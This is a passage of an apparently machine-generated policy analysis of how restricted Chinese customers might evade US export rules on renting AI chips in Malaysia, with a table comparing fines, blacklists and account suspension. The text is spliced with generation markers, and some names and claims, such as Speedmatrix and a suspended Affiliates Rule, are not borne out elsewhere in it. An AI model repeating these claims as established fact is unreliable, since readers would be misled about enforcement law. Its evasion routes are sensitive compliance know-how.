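A restricted customer that loses its chips in Malaysia can look for a supplier the rule doesn't cover, such as one in the United States, since section 744.24 applies only to foreign data centres. Chinese companies were already doing this before the rule. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. No published figures yet show customers moving there because of the rule. Distance hardly matters for training a model, because a month-long run loses little if the data arrives a few hours later. The risk for the customer is political, because a US provider is subject to US courts and Congress could close the gap quickly.

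US policy might widen this gap. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by President Trump about restricting the data centres that US companies operate abroad. If those companies put more of their chips in the United States, more of the world's rentable capacity would be outside section 744.24.

Splitting a large rental among unconnected operators is also legal if each part stays under the threshold. A customer could rent as many racks as Indosat bought for INF Tech by taking four from each of eight operators. Chinese companies already use several cloud providers, but there is no evidence yet that they are dividing their work to avoid this rule. Officials could detect such splitting only by combining the suppliers' reports, as with American pharmacies' orders, but the Bureau has no such reports for compute.

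Operators could also buy chips that aren't American, but the Bureau claims authority over many of these because their makers used US technology. In May 2025, Mondaq reports, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" US rules. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend processors, and her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. The episode suggests that some operators were interested in Chinese chips and that US pressure worked at the time. It is weak evidence of current demand, because Nvidia chips are now harder to rent.

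Customers can also use the 90 days before the deadline to train a model. In that time, a customer with 3,000 H100s could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, close to the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. A company expecting to lose its chips on 17 February has a strong incentive to run them at full capacity until then and take the finished model home. Nobody has yet published usage data that would show whether this is happening. Some longer-term plans are also continuing. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* relays a New York Times report about a Malaysian data centre, due to open in 2027, that is expected to supply a large Chinese technology company. The data centre would almost certainly need a licence.

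### Fines, blacklists and suspended accounts

The remedies differ most in what they do to the restricted customer, who is the reason for the rule.

| Remedy | What the Bureau needs | Effect on the operator | Effect on the restricted customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | A violation, and assets it can collect from | Loses money | None directly |
| Refusal of new chips | A licence application to refuse | Can't expand or modernise | None until the chips age |
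| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe the operator is a risk | Loses most US supplies, including parts and software | Service declines slowly |
| Suspension of service | The operator's cooperation, usually under a licence condition | Loses one customer's revenue | Loses the compute at once |

The maximum civil fine for each violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It isn't obvious how to value a transfer when nothing is sold. If the provider charges $2 an hour per chip (an invented price), its restricted customer's 3,000 chips bring in about $53 million a year, and a fine of twice that would be $105 million. But if the provider thinks the Bureau has only a one-in-four chance of catching it and collecting, the expected fine is $26 million, which is less than the revenue from breaking the rule. Fines work better on large companies with US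 business. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of hard drives without licences.

Cutting off supplies can work on a foreign company that would ignore a fine. In April 2018 the Bureau barred US companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and within a month ZTE announced it had stopped its main operations. The ban ended in July after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. But ZTE needed a constant flow of American components, while a data centre can run for years on the chips it already has.

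While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, adding a company to the Entity List doesn't automatically restrict its separately incorporated subsidiaries. Unless the Bureau also names Speedmatrix, a supplier could still have a lawful way to ship to it, although any supplier aware of the news reports would be taking a considerable risk.

Once a violation has occurred, the Bureau can act against anyone who knowingly keeps using the chips. A general prohibition in the export regulations forbids selling, servicing, financing or using an item known to have been part of a violation. If the provider unlawfully transferred its chips, Nvidia might have to stop supporting them, and a hospital that knew about the violation might need permission to keep running its own jobs on them. This would put severe pressure on the provider, but mostly by disrupting customers who did nothing wrong.

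Suspending the account does the least damage to anyone else and is the only remedy that stops the computing immediately. The Bureau can't order a Malaysian company to do it, so it would have to make suspension a condition of a licence or offer a lower penalty to an operator that acts quickly. But the customer would still keep whatever it had already trained. With 3,000 chips, the customer could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's final run in about 39 days. Every stage of the Megaspeed case except the first inspection has taken the Bureau far longer than that.
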